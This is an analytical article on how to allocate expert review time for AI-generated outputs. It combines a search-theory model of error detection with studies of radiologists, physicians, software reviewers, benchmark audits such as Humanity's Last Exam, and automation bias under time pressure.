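The experts' hours are limited, so the organiser often can't give every draft its best checking time. Suppose they have 600 minutes for 100 drafts, ten of which contain one error each, and k is still five minutes. If they spend six minutes on every draft, they find about 7.0 of the ten errors.

The experts could do better with a screen, a quick way to pick out the riskier drafts, such as an automatic citation check or a rule that flags any draft about an unusual case. If the screen picks 30 drafts that contain eight of the ten errors, the experts can spend 16 minutes on each of those and 1.7 on each of the rest, and they find about 8.3 errors. But if the screen is no better than chance, the 30 drafts contain only three errors, and the experts find about 4.9 with the same plan. That is fewer than they would find with no screen, because the plan takes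 time away from drafts that are just as likely to contain errors.

| Minutes on each flagged draft | Minutes on each other draft | Errors found if the screen works | Errors found if it is no better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 14 | 2.6 | 8.3 | 5.6 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 0 | 7.9 | 2.9 |

Reviewers find as many errors with the 14-minute plan as with the 16-minute plan when the screen works, and miss fewer when it doesn't. The 16-minute plan is better than dividing the time equally only if more than six of the ten errors are among the 30 flagged drafts. For the 14-minute plan, the threshold is about five and a half. The 14-minute plan is therefore safer unless the organiser has tested the screen thoroughly.

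Morse shows that when effort is scarce, the best search leaves out the less likely areas completely, which he admits is counterintuitive. In this example, experts with less than about 335 minutes would find the most errors by ignoring the 70 unflagged drafts, assuming the screen keeps working. But an organisation that never reads unflagged drafts will not notice if the AI starts making a kind of error that the screen misses, so it should still read a few of them at random.

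An organiser should test whether the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy before using it to decide which outputs need a longer check. Screening by confidence takes no extra work, but AMIE's confidence grew whether or not its diagnoses were right.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) suggests how much a good screen might save. It simulates checking food-benefit cases in the United States for payment errors, rather than checking AI drafts. Reviewers who chose what to check by risk alone could bring all 27 jurisdictions below the target error rate, but at a median of 2.8 times the cost of combining that method with AI flags. That ratio assumes ordinary checks succeed 80% of the time. It fell to 2.5 when they succeeded 90% of the time, so a screen is worth a little less when ordinary checking is good. The simulation counted the same review time for false flags as for true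 ones, normally five minutes each, as any fair test of a screen should. But it also assumed that a successful check corrected every error in the category reviewed, which most real reviews don't do.

### One long review or two short ones

The organiser could give two experts three minutes each instead of giving one expert six. In the model, this doesn't change the chance of missing an error, because only the total checking time matters. One expert misses an error with probability e^(−3/5), about 55%, after three minutes. Two experts working independently both miss it with probability 55% × 55%, about 30%, the same as for one expert after six minutes.

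In practice the two arrangements differ, first because every reviewer has to read the request and work out what the draft is for. If that takes one minute, one expert has five of the six minutes left for searching and finds 63% of errors. Two experts splitting the six minutes have four left between them and find 55%. For a long contract or an unfamiliar codebase, where this preparation may take half an hour, it could take up most of two short reviews.

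Splitting the review time between two experts can catch more errors when their expertise differs. Suppose half the errors in a set of drafts are legal and half are arithmetical, and each expert can find only their own kind. A lawyer with six minutes finds about 35% of all the errors, while a lawyer and an accountant with three minutes each together find 45%.

Experts in the same field have blind spots too. Suppose each expert would never find 20% of errors. If two experts have the same blind spots, splitting the review time between them gains nothing. If their blind spots are unrelated, the gain depends on how much time there is. With six minutes in total, one expert finds 56% of errors and two find 59%, which hardly justifies finding a second reviewer. With 20 minutes in total, one expert finds 79% and two find 90%, because the lone expert has by then found nearly everything they can, while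 a second can find some of what is left. So a second reviewer is most useful when reviews are long and their training differs from the first reviewer's.

All of this assumes that the reviewers work separately. A reviewer may well check less carefully after seeing that a colleague has approved the draft, or when they know that someone else will check it later, so the two reviews may provide less scrutiny than two independent ones.

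Double review also adds false alarms. If two experts each independently reject 10% of good drafts, and either can reject a draft, together they reject 19% of the good ones. Someone then has to sort out the disputed drafts, so the planned review time should include that work.

### Many quick judgements combined

If two short reviews can equal one long one, perhaps many very short ones can too. Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016), in *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, tried an extreme version of this with online workers who labelled images. The workers watched a stream of pictures, each shown for a tenth of a second, and pressed a key whenever they saw, for example, a dog. They missed some, and other pictures had usually gone by before they pressed the key. Krishna and colleagues showed each worker the pictures in a different random order and allowed for the typical delay in pressing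 the key, so they could work out from the combined key presses which pictures the workers had meant.

Five hurried workers found 81% of the matching pictures, while three workers who took as long as they liked found 96%. In both groups, 97% of the pictures labelled as matching did match. The hurried group spent a combined half second on each picture, compared with 5.1 seconds for the unhurried group, whose members took about 1.7 seconds each. With ten hurried workers, the share found rose to 96%, still in about a fifth of the unhurried group's time. The method also worked on short texts. Two workers who saw each article for two seconds found 81% of those on a given topic, compared with 94% for three unhurried readers.

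Combining judgements can make up for haste, but these workers were looking for dogs, which a person can recognise at a glance. Making sure that a picture has no dog takes longer, because a person has to look over the whole picture. When Krishna and colleagues asked workers to react to pictures *without* a dog, the share they found at a tenth of a second per picture fell from 94% to 31%. To bring it back to 90%, the researchers had to show each picture for half a second, which made the technique only twice as fast as ordinary labelling instead of nine times.

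Approving an AI output is more like the task without the dog, because the expert has to rule out errors, and a wrong dosage doesn't stand out the way a dog does in a picture. Hurried workers also tended to miss the same kind of picture: 72% of the pictures they missed showed untypical examples. Adding more people helps less when they all overlook the same things. Quick combined judgements may help screen for obvious faults, such as a reply on the wrong subject, but the experiment gives no reason to trust them for approving a proof or a prescription.

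### Where the formula can mislead

The simple curve implies that any expert would eventually find every error. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, judged the exponential assumption fairly realistic for many military searches but unsuitable for others. In expert review, some errors are outside what a given expert knows, and others leave no trace in the material the expert sees, like the symptom missing from g-AMIE's note.

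It is easy to add a ceiling. If a is the share of errors that the expert is able to find, then

s(V) = a · (1 − e^(−V/k)) and V* = k · ln(a · q(c − R)/k)

With a = 80% and the other values as before, the best checking time falls from 12.3 to 11.2 minutes, and missed errors rise from 0.85 to 2.8 per 100 drafts. Two of those 2.8 errors would get through even if the expert spent all day on each draft. To catch or prevent them, the organisation needs a different expert, an automatic test or better source material, because a longer time limit would only add to the cost.

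Errors also differ in difficulty. Suppose half of them take one minute to find on average and the other half take nine. The overall mean is still five minutes, but the curve is steeper at first and flatter later. A three-minute review finds 62% of all errors, compared with the 45% that the simple formula gives, but it finds 95% of the easy errors and only 28% of the hard ones. A subtle flaw in a proof often matters more than a misprint. If the hard errors are also the harmful ones, the overall detection rate makes the review look safer than it is.

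Some of the other simplifications in Lijo's version matter less. It assumes that reviewers keep checking for the full time after they find an error. If they stop at the first one, they miss 0.77 errors per 100 drafts in the example instead of 0.85. It also assumes at most one error per draft, which is plainly wrong for a long report. If the errors are equally hard to find and each causes its own damage, q can stand for the average number of errors per draft. A report with one error on average should then get about 24 minutes of checking.

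The basic search model has no false alarms. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) uses a different model, in which the reviewer gathers uncertain evidence and the false alarm rate stays fixed. Detection improves more slowly in this model. For a reviewer who finds half the errors and wrongly rejects 10% of good drafts, doubling the evidence raises the detection rate to 70%, and quadrupling it raises the rate to 90%. The simple search formula gives 75% and 94% for two and four times the minutes. An organiser whose experts often argue about whether something is an error should expect extra minutes to help less than the search formula predicts.

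The most important number to measure is k. Unlike q and c, it affects the answer directly, and its effect is hard to guess. With the other values unchanged, the best checking time is 12.3 minutes when k is five minutes and nearly 22 minutes when k is 20 minutes. When k is an hour, the best checking time drops to zero, because at that pace an expert's time costs more than the errors do.

Organisers can also easily underestimate k. An organiser might run a pilot with a three-minute limit and average the times reviewers took to find each error. If the true k is five minutes, the average will be about 1.4 minutes, because it leaves out every error that would have taken longer than three minutes to find. The formula would then give a checking time of about five minutes, and 3.6 errors per 100 drafts would get through.

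The remedy is to count unsuccessful searches too. The organiser gives reviewers drafts with seeded errors, adds up all the minutes they spend looking, including those spent on errors they never find, and divides by the number of errors found. With 100 seeded errors and a three-minute limit for each, reviewers should find about 45 in a total of 61 minutes and spend another 165 minutes failing to find the other 55. That makes 226 minutes for 45 errors, or five minutes each, which is correct. If some errors are impossible for these reviewers to find, this method overestimates k, so it helps to try a much longer limit on some drafts and see where detection levels off.

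The pilot should use ordinary reviewers on an ordinary working day. Morse recalls that the radar on planes hunting German submarines usually searched a path only a half to a third as wide as its manufacturer claimed. The manufacturer had measured well-tuned sets in a laboratory, while the planes carried worn equipment and tired operators. If k is five minutes for fresh volunteers but 10 to 15 minutes for reviewers at the end of a working day, a three-minute review at that hour finds only 18 to 26% of the errors instead of 45%.

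## What studies of faster and slower expert review found

Under the search model, an expert who spends more minutes on an output finds more of its errors. Experiments on radiologists and records of software reviews support this. Studies of medical diagnosis have had mixed results, and in some the quickest answers were the most accurate. Nearly all of this research concerns human work or medical images. Of the studies below, only GDPval timed experts as they judged AI outputs, so the other findings apply to AI outputs by analogy.

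### Radiologists at double speed

Reading a scan resembles verifying a long AI output, because the radiologist searches a lot of material for something that may not be there. In *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors* (2015), Evgeniya Sokolovskaya of Monmouth Medical Center in New Jersey and her colleagues tested how working faster affects radiologists' accuracy. They first measured how fast each of five radiologists normally worked. Each radiologist then reported on 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at normal speed, and on 12 others of similar difficulty at twice that speed. The five had 6 major misses in 60 scans at normal speed and 16 in 60 at double speed, with four of them doing worse when they worked faster.

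That is an increase from 10% to about 27%, but the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 30 percentage points. Even that range may be too narrow, because it treats the scans as independent when only five people read them all. The result still fits the search model, which would predict major misses in 22 to 32% of scans at double speed if at least half of the scans contained a major finding. Sokolovskaya called for a larger study at several hospitals, with a mix of cases closer to radiologists' ordinary workload. A review by Muroff and Berlin, described in Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, found that many other articles about speed and accuracy also rely on a few radiologists reading a limited number of scans.

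Haste can also reduce false alarms. In an earlier experiment by Edwards and colleagues, fourteen radiologists reported on 90 images in three batches, each at a different speed, and raised fewer false alarms under time pressure. Nearly all of them halved their reporting time, though they said they couldn't have kept up that pace. Fewer false alarms are not necessarily an improvement, because a reader who skips half of an image will also raise fewer of them. An organisation that hears only about good outputs its experts wrongly rejected could conclude that a tight time limit had made the reviews better.

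Hurried readers seem to overlook things more than they misjudge them. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, attributes 60 to 80% of radiologists' errors to failing to notice an abnormality that is visible in retrospect, and the rest to noticing it but misunderstanding what it means. Researchers who classified 254 errors by neuroradiologists found that oversights came at faster reading rates than misinterpretations, about 6.0 cases an hour compared with 5.0. If the same holds for AI outputs, most of the errors a hurried expert misses will be ones they would recognise at once if someone pointed them out.

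More time doesn't help an expert who stops looking early. Brady describes a set of 1,269 radiology errors, 22% of which occurred because the radiologist stopped looking after finding one abnormality. An expert correcting an AI draft needs to find every error in it, but could easily stop after finding the first.

### Physicians who believed they were behind schedule

Diagnosing a written case involves less searching. A physician can read the whole case in a minute or two and spends the rest of the time thinking of possible explanations. ALQahtani's (2021) doctoral thesis includes three experiments on time pressure and diagnosis, which didn't all give the same result.

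*Does time pressure have a negative effect on diagnostic accuracy?* (2016) reports an experiment with senior internal medicine residents (physicians in specialist training) at three hospitals in Saudi Arabia. Each resident diagnosed eight written cases on a computer. The researchers randomly divided the residents into two groups and showed one group a message after each case saying that they were behind schedule. That group had a mean accuracy of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.51 for the other group, and so made 37% more errors.

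The message made the residents feel short of time without reducing the time they had, so worry may have caused part of the harm. *Factors underlying suboptimal diagnostic performance in physicians under time pressure* reports a later experiment on this question. Physicians under time pressure spent 86 seconds on each case, less than half the 182 seconds the others spent, and their accuracy was about a sixth lower, at 0.44 compared with 0.53. They also reported more stress and thought of fewer plausible alternative diagnoses.

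*The Influence of Time Pressure and Case Complexity on Physicians' Diagnostic Performance* (ALQahtani, Rotgans and colleagues, 2016) reports the remaining experiment, in which 37 senior residents diagnosed straightforward and complex cases. Complexity greatly reduced accuracy, but time pressure made no measurable difference on either kind of case. The researchers suggest that future studies apply stronger time pressure. They may be right, but a study this small could also have missed a moderate effect.

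The first experiment offers another possible explanation. The researchers found that time pressure reduced accuracy only for residents of intermediate experience, and only on cases that weren't too difficult. This makes some sense, because extra time wouldn't help a physician who recognises the disease at once or has never heard of it. But the study was small and the researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so this is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

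### Lines of code per hour

In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (2009), Kemerer and Paulk studied two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246. The developers used the Personal Software Process, in which they record their time and defects and review their own designs and code. Reviewing speed had a significant effect on the share of defects they removed, even after the researchers allowed for differences in ability. At the recommended rate of 200 lines of code an hour or less, developers found nearly two-thirds of the defects in design reviews and more than half of those in code reviews.

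At that rate, a 1,000-line pull request from an AI agent would take five hours to review, and the reviewer would still miss a large share of the defects. Reviewers of AI code may need to go even slower, because these developers were reviewing their own code, which they already understood.

The developers also chose their own speed, unlike Sokolovskaya's radiologists. Those who reviewed slowly may have been more careful in other ways that the researchers couldn't measure, so slowing down a careless reviewer might not produce the same gain. NASA likewise recommends a range of pages per hour for its inspection meetings, based on its own inspection records from the early 1990s.

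### The five-minute rule in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam asked experts to review thousands of very hard questions in a few minutes each, and later audits found that many of the official answers were doubtful. The hasty review may have contributed to this, but it is hard to say how much.

Contributors submitted a question, an answer and an explanation. Before any human reviewed a question, the organisers tried it on several leading AI models. An exact-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if all but one of them did. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models couldn't answer.

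Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each question one to three reviews. *Humanity's Last Exam* includes their instructions, which estimate three to five minutes per review. Reviewers were supposed to check whether the answer was plausible, but they did not have to if they lacked the background or if solving the question would take more than five minutes. They could also mark a question as "unsure". They scored questions mostly on difficulty, originality and clear wording. In a second round, the organisers and their best reviewers chose which questions to keep. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, shows the 13,000 submissions narrowing to 6,000 candidates and then to a public set of 2,500.

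Reviewers therefore graded each question against a rubric, and checking the answer was optional. A question could pass every stage even if only its author had solved it.

FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed errors when it tested its agents on the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It used AI analysis and human review to estimate that published research contradicted the official answers to 29% of the text-only questions in those subjects, give or take 3.7 percentage points. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

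The benchmark's organisers had run two audits of their own before release, each on 300 questions. Experts from leading American research universities examined the questions, and the question writers could reply to objections. After the first audit identified common kinds of faulty question, the organisers removed or revised others like them, then drew a new sample for the second. They later carried out a separate review of questions in biology, chemistry and health.

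| Audit | Questions | What counted against a question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Published research contradicts the answer | 29% (± 3.7) |
| Organisers' second audit | 300 from across the benchmark | Experts disagree with the answer after hearing from its author | 15.4% |
| Organisers' later review | Biology, chemistry and health | Several reviewers considered together disagree with the answer | About 18% |
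| The same review, counted more strictly | Biology, chemistry and health | At least one reviewer disagrees with the answer | 25% |

The organisers call the 18% a rate of expert disagreement, though people often quote it as their estimate of the error rate. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% comes from how many reviewers must object before a question counts as faulty. When one dissenting reviewer is enough, the organisers' figure rises to 25%, just below the bottom of FutureHouse's range.

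None of these figures exactly measures the share of wrong answers. A published paper can be wrong, or can describe different conditions from those in the question. Some contributors drew on their own unpublished experiments, which a literature search can't confirm. Some multiple-choice questions asked only for the most plausible option, so a reviewer looking for a perfect answer would object to a sound question. In several cases one reviewer knew of a crucial source, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. So a single objection could be mistaken or could come from the only person who knew the answer.

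Even the lowest figure is bad for an answer key, but the five-minute rule isn't necessarily the cause, because the organisers selected questions that AI models got wrong. A model that answers correctly appears to fail if the official answer is wrong, so this selection keeps faulty questions while removing most of the sound ones.

Suppose contributors had made mistakes in only 3% of 70,000 questions, and the models never made the same mistakes. All 2,100 faulty questions would then be among the 13,000 that reached reviewers, making up 16% of them. The error rate would have risen fivefold before expert review began. The real increase was probably smaller, since some of the 70,000 must have been new versions of the same question, and models sometimes make the same mistake as a contributor. But selection alone could produce an error rate close to the one the organisers found.

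The incentives for contributors may have made the problem worse. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, including $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions, and co-authorship for anyone whose question they accepted. Contributors therefore had a strong reason to keep submitting questions until they found one the models got wrong. Under the five-minute rule, reviewers could check a question for longer but didn't have to, so the rule alone doesn't show how long they actually spent.

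The organisers would have had to randomly assign half of the 13,000 questions to a five-minute review and half to an hour-long review, then audit both groups, to isolate the effect of time. Without that comparison, nobody knows how many of the errors a longer review would have caught. Reviewers surely missed some because nobody required them to work out the answers, but that doesn't show that the time rule caused an error rate of 18% or 29%.

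A quick check of all the questions, followed by a longer check of those that were kept, might have helped with little extra work. By the organisers' own estimates, the first round of reviews would have taken between 650 and 3,250 hours. Spending an hour checking each of the 2,500 questions in the final public set would have taken 2,500 hours. The organisers did some of this longer checking later, when they recruited students to solve a sample of questions in full and invited the public to report errors. Organisers of other reviews could use quick checks to discard unsuitable outputs and save the long check for those that people will rely on.

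### Studies in which speed did no harm

In several studies of diagnosis, working faster did not lead to more errors. *The Relationship Between Response Time and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Sherbino and colleagues, 2012) timed Canadian medical residents as they diagnosed written cases and found that the quicker diagnoses were more often correct.

*The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors* (Norman et al., 2014) tested whether asking physicians to slow down would improve their diagnoses. The researchers told 96 residents to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and told 108 residents the following year to be careful, thorough and reflective. Both groups diagnosed 20 cases on a computer. The careful group averaged 89 seconds per case and was right 45.0% of the time, while the quick group averaged 69 seconds and was right 44.5% of the time. Residents were grouped by year rather than at random, but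 a large benefit from slowing down would probably still have shown.

Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2015), whose team included Norman, also cite their earlier finding that time pressure alone didn't increase errors. They then designed an experiment to examine interruptions as well. Time pressure and interruptions usually occur together in a busy clinic, so people may blame haste for errors that interruptions cause.

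Hospital records from radiology also show no clear link between speed and errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a study that compared reports with and without discrepancies. Radiologists spent an average of 25.8 minutes on the CT scans with discrepancies and 25.0 minutes on the others. For X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. The radiologists didn't know that anyone would study their times, so they had no reason to change how they worked. But the study included only 27 CT scans with discrepancies, and reporting times varied so much that it could easily have missed a difference of several minutes.

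A time limit can be useful for some simple judgements. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena and colleagues (2016) asked online workers whether documents were relevant to a search query. Limiting their time did no harm, and their judgements matched those of professional assessors best when they had 25 to 30 seconds per document. The workers weren't experts, though, and seeing what a document is about is much easier than checking every claim in it.

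These results are compatible with the radiology and software findings if extra time helps only when experts can use it to get more information. A radiologist working at double speed leaves parts of the scan unexamined, and a programmer skimming a long change leaves lines unread, so more time lets them look at what they would have skipped. The residents in Norman's study had already read the whole case and had nothing to look up, so another 20 seconds gave them no new information.

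Experts can judge some AI outputs quickly, but others take longer. An expert may know within seconds whether a two-sentence reply to a patient is safe, and more time may add little. A 50-page report or a long proof contains far more than an expert can examine in a few minutes. Even a short reply can need a slow check if its accuracy depends on the patient's record. Telling reviewers to "take more care" is therefore unlikely to achieve much by itself. Organisers would do better to specify what reviewers should do with the extra time, such as opening each cited source or recalculating the totals.

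### Why quick answers are often the right ones

Experts answer easy questions quickly and usually get them right, and they spend longer on hard questions and get more of them wrong. Because of this selection effect, the greater accuracy of quick answers doesn't show that answering quickly makes people more accurate. The residents studied by ALQahtani and colleagues were both faster and more accurate on straightforward cases. In Norman's study, wrong diagnoses took about 17 seconds longer than right ones in both groups.

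An invented example shows how misleading this can be. An expert reviews 60 easy outputs and 40 hard ones. With one minute per output, the expert judges 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones correctly. With three minutes, those figures rise to 95% and 60%.

| Minutes per output | Correct verdicts on 60 easy outputs | Correct verdicts on 40 hard outputs | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for every output | 54 | 16 | 70 |
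| One for easy outputs, three for hard ones | 54 | 24 | 78 |
| Three for every output | 57 | 24 | 81 |

Left alone, the expert would probably work as in the middle row. In the records, one-minute verdicts would then be right 90% of the time and three-minute verdicts only 60%. If a manager concluded that long reviews were a waste of time and set a one-minute limit, the expert would get eight more verdicts wrong per 100 outputs. In this example, extra time improves accuracy on both kinds of output, even though the records seem to show the opposite.

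Differences between experts can have the same effect. Someone who knows a field well may be both quicker and more accurate than a colleague, but the colleague won't become more accurate by hurrying. The selection effect may also explain why the hospital records showed no link between time and discrepancies. If difficult scans take longer and lead to more errors, they could hide the harm from rushing other scans.

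Organisers therefore can't set a time limit from ordinary records of how long reviews take. They need to give similar outputs different amounts of time, chosen at random, as Sokolovskaya's team did with scans. The records may still help identify difficult outputs. If an expert spends far longer than usual on an output, it may need a second reviewer, especially if the expert approves it.

### When an expert's quick judgement can be trusted

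Some experts can make good judgements in seconds. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied how people such as fire commanders make good decisions under pressure, had expected to disagree about intuition. But in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The situation must contain cues reliably connected to what is true or what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those cues. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgement is right.

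Chess meets both conditions, because the rules are stable and a player soon finds out whether a move was bad. Picking individual shares doesn't, because prices depend on many things nobody can foresee and a good result may be luck. The same person can have reliable intuition about one part of their job and poor intuition about another.

Expert review of AI outputs often fails the first condition. Careless formatting and clumsy sentences can be signs of careless work in a person's report, and reviewers may have learned to rely on them. But in AI outputs, appearance and accuracy can vary separately. Patwardhan and colleagues found that among the models they compared, Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did particularly well on accuracy. An expert who judged by appearance would have trusted the less accurate model on calculations.

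The cues also change quickly. Stray black squares appeared in more than half of the PDF files that GPT-5 produced for GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues eliminated them with a longer prompt that told the model to check its work, including how its files looked. A reviewer who had learned to treat the squares as a sign of poor work would then have lost that cue, and other cues may disappear whenever a supplier releases a new model.

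A confident tone is no better as a cue. Humanity's Last Exam asked models to state how confident they were in each answer. The eight models tested before the exam's release were right between 2.7% and 13.4% of the time, yet often gave wrong answers with high confidence. GPT-5, tested later, was more accurate and better calibrated (its stated confidence was closer to its actual accuracy), but it was still far too confident. The questions were deliberately difficult, so the same models may have been better calibrated on ordinary work.

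Whether reviewers meet the second condition depends on the job. A programmer who runs tests on AI-written code can learn within minutes that a first impression was wrong. A physician who approves a drafted reply may never hear whether the advice was good, because the patient recovers anyway or goes elsewhere. The physician may have excellent intuition about the disease but have had little chance to learn how AI drafts go wrong. Years of experience in medicine or law therefore don't justify quick approval on their own. The expert also needs to practice on outputs from the system in question and find out afterwards which approvals were mistakes.

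Intuition is easier to trust for rejecting an output than for approving one, because a single serious error is enough to reject it. An experienced pharmacist who sees a dose that looks ten times too high has good reason to stop and check. An organiser could therefore let experts reject on instinct but ask for a proper check before they approve.

### More than an hour per output, and still no agreement

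Giving experts plenty of time doesn't guarantee that they will reach the same verdict. GDPval's experts spent over an hour on each comparison, and their agreement score was 70.8%. The score is easy to misread, because it isn't the share of comparisons on which two experts gave the same verdict. Each expert's verdict counts as 1 if they preferred the AI's work, 0 if they preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. For two verdicts H₁ and H₂ on the same piece of work, agreement is

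1 − |H₁ − H₂|

A pair of experts scores 1 if they give the same verdict, 0.5 if only one of them declares a tie, and 0 if they prefer opposite pieces.

Two people choosing at random between the AI's work and the human's would score 50% on average, or about 56% if they chose among all three verdicts. The experts' 70.8% is clearly better than chance, but less impressive than it first appears. Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automatic grader, and its agreement with the experts was 65.7%, only about five points lower than the experts' agreement with one another.

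Some of this disagreement is about taste, since the experts were free to consider style and appearance. Patwardhan and colleagues gave other experts a sample of GPT-5 outputs that the first expert had ranked below the human's work. The new experts most often considered GPT-5's version acceptable but weaker than the human's. They thought it was better in about 23% of cases, and rated roughly 29% as bad or catastrophic. An organisation that only needs to know whether an output is usable might see more agreement than one that asks which of two usable outputs is better.

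Unclear instructions probably explain less, since the experts rated 89% of the tasks as well specified. The results don't show whether experts who took longer agreed more often. Comparing fast and slow graders would introduce the same selection effect, because the closest contests probably take longest to judge.

Experts also disagree with themselves. Brady describes a study in which three experienced radiologists reread 60 CT scans without seeing the original reports. They had major disagreements with the original report on 26% of the scans a colleague had first reported and 32% of the scans they had reported themselves. The groups of scans were too small to show that radiologists agree less with themselves than with others, but the result shows that an expert's first verdict isn't a dependable standard for judging later ones, even the same expert's.

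Mathematics should leave less room for taste, and mathematicians can take days over a hard problem, but mathematics benchmarks have had serious errors too. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. In June 2026, Epoch published a correction that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Those errors didn't necessarily all make the final answer wrong, but 42% is still far too high to assume that an expert-written problem has a correct answer because specialists had plenty of time to work on it.

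How reviewers spend their time may matter as much as how much time they have. A mathematician who follows a solution line by line can accept a false step as easily after an hour as after five minutes, if the step looks natural in context. One who works out the answer independently takes longer but has a real chance of getting a different result, which would show that one of the two is wrong.

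## Hurried reviewers who see the AI's answer first

In most expert review, the AI's answer is already on the screen, which makes it harder for reviewers to work out an answer independently. Without the AI's answer, a pathologist estimating what share of the cells in an image are cancerous must study the image to arrive at a number. If the screen shows "40%", the pathologist only has to decide whether that looks wrong. Agreeing is quicker than disagreeing, which requires a reason and usually a better number.

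Hurried reviewers might be more likely to accept the displayed answer simply because agreeing is quickest. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* that anchoring also contributes. People who see a number tend to adjust from it until they reach something plausible, and they stop sooner when they are short of time. Reviewers may also check less because they think the AI is rarely wrong, but that over-trust doesn't depend on seeing the answer first.

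### Automation bias and weight of advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice, especially when the person would have been right alone. A reviewer who agrees with a wrong answer might have made the same mistake unaided, so a strict count includes only cases in which the expert was right alone and then switched to the AI's wrong answer. In a 2012 review of medical studies, Goddard and colleagues found rates of 6 to 11% on this measure.

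Seeing a wrong AI answer can make reviewers much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the product look credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experiment didn't compare fast and slow readers, so it doesn't show how haste would change the effect.

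When the answer is a number, researchers can also measure how far the advice moved someone. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − own first estimate) / (AI's estimate − own first estimate)

Suppose an expert's own estimate is 20, the AI's is 40, and the expert settles on 30. The expert has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.5. An expert who ignores the AI scores 0, and one who adopts its estimate scores 1.

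A high weight can be reasonable, since moving about halfway towards advice is generally sensible when the adviser is well intentioned and reached its estimate independently. People typically move only about 30% of the way, though general practitioners who used an AI system to assess cancer risk moved about 54%. Reliance becomes harmful when the expert was closer to the truth than the AI.

### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

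In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) tested whether time pressure makes experts rely more on AI. Their 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two pathologists in training and one other specialist who works with pathology samples. More than half had over 15 years' experience.

The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches of stained tissue. Pathologists usually make this estimate by eye because counting the cells takes too long. The estimate affects treatment because genetic tests need a minimum amount of tumour DNA, and a sample with too little can produce a false negative.

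Each expert first judged all 20 images alone. After a two-week break, they judged the same images again with the AI's estimate on the screen. The AI also showed a typical example of each kind of cell, and the expert could turn on coloured dots marking the cells the AI had detected. The AI was a real system that was accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on many of the others.

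In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*) first calculated a limit of about seven seconds, but people in a pilot found it too short. The researchers then chose ten seconds, the average time of the fastest person in the pilot. Once three-quarters of the time had passed, the screen blurred the image and any AI advice. Experts could still answer after the countdown ended.

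Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, analysed the same experiment in more detail.

| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error when judging alone (percentage points) | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| Reliance on the AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct assessments overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
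| Average error in those overturned cases (percentage points) | 19.42 | 27.79 |

Experts were significantly more accurate with the AI, but practice may explain some of the gain because the AI round always came second. The overall effect of time pressure on accuracy was not significant (p = 0.19). If time pressure had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur about one time in five. The interaction between AI and time pressure wasn't significant either (p = 0.46), so there is no good evidence that the AI reduced any harm from time pressure.

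A separate test of the estimates made alone found that the countdown made them worse (p = 0.045), but the test was one-tailed, so it looked for a change in one direction only. The usual two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.09. However, the main analysis seems to have treated each expert's four averages as if from four different people. That would have made it less likely to detect a real effect, so the p-value of 0.19 is weak evidence that haste is harmless.

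### What the 7% figure means

To count cases of automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues classified an estimate as right if it was on the correct side of a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 judgements made with AI, experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and overturned a correct assessment in the other 38, about 7% of all 560.

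By this measure the AI's advice did slightly more harm than good, even though it brought the estimates closer to the truth on average. Moving from 27% to 24% can make a correct classification wrong, while a large improvement from 90% to 70% leaves the classification unchanged. An organisation needs to decide which kind of error matters before it judges whether AI advice helps its experts.

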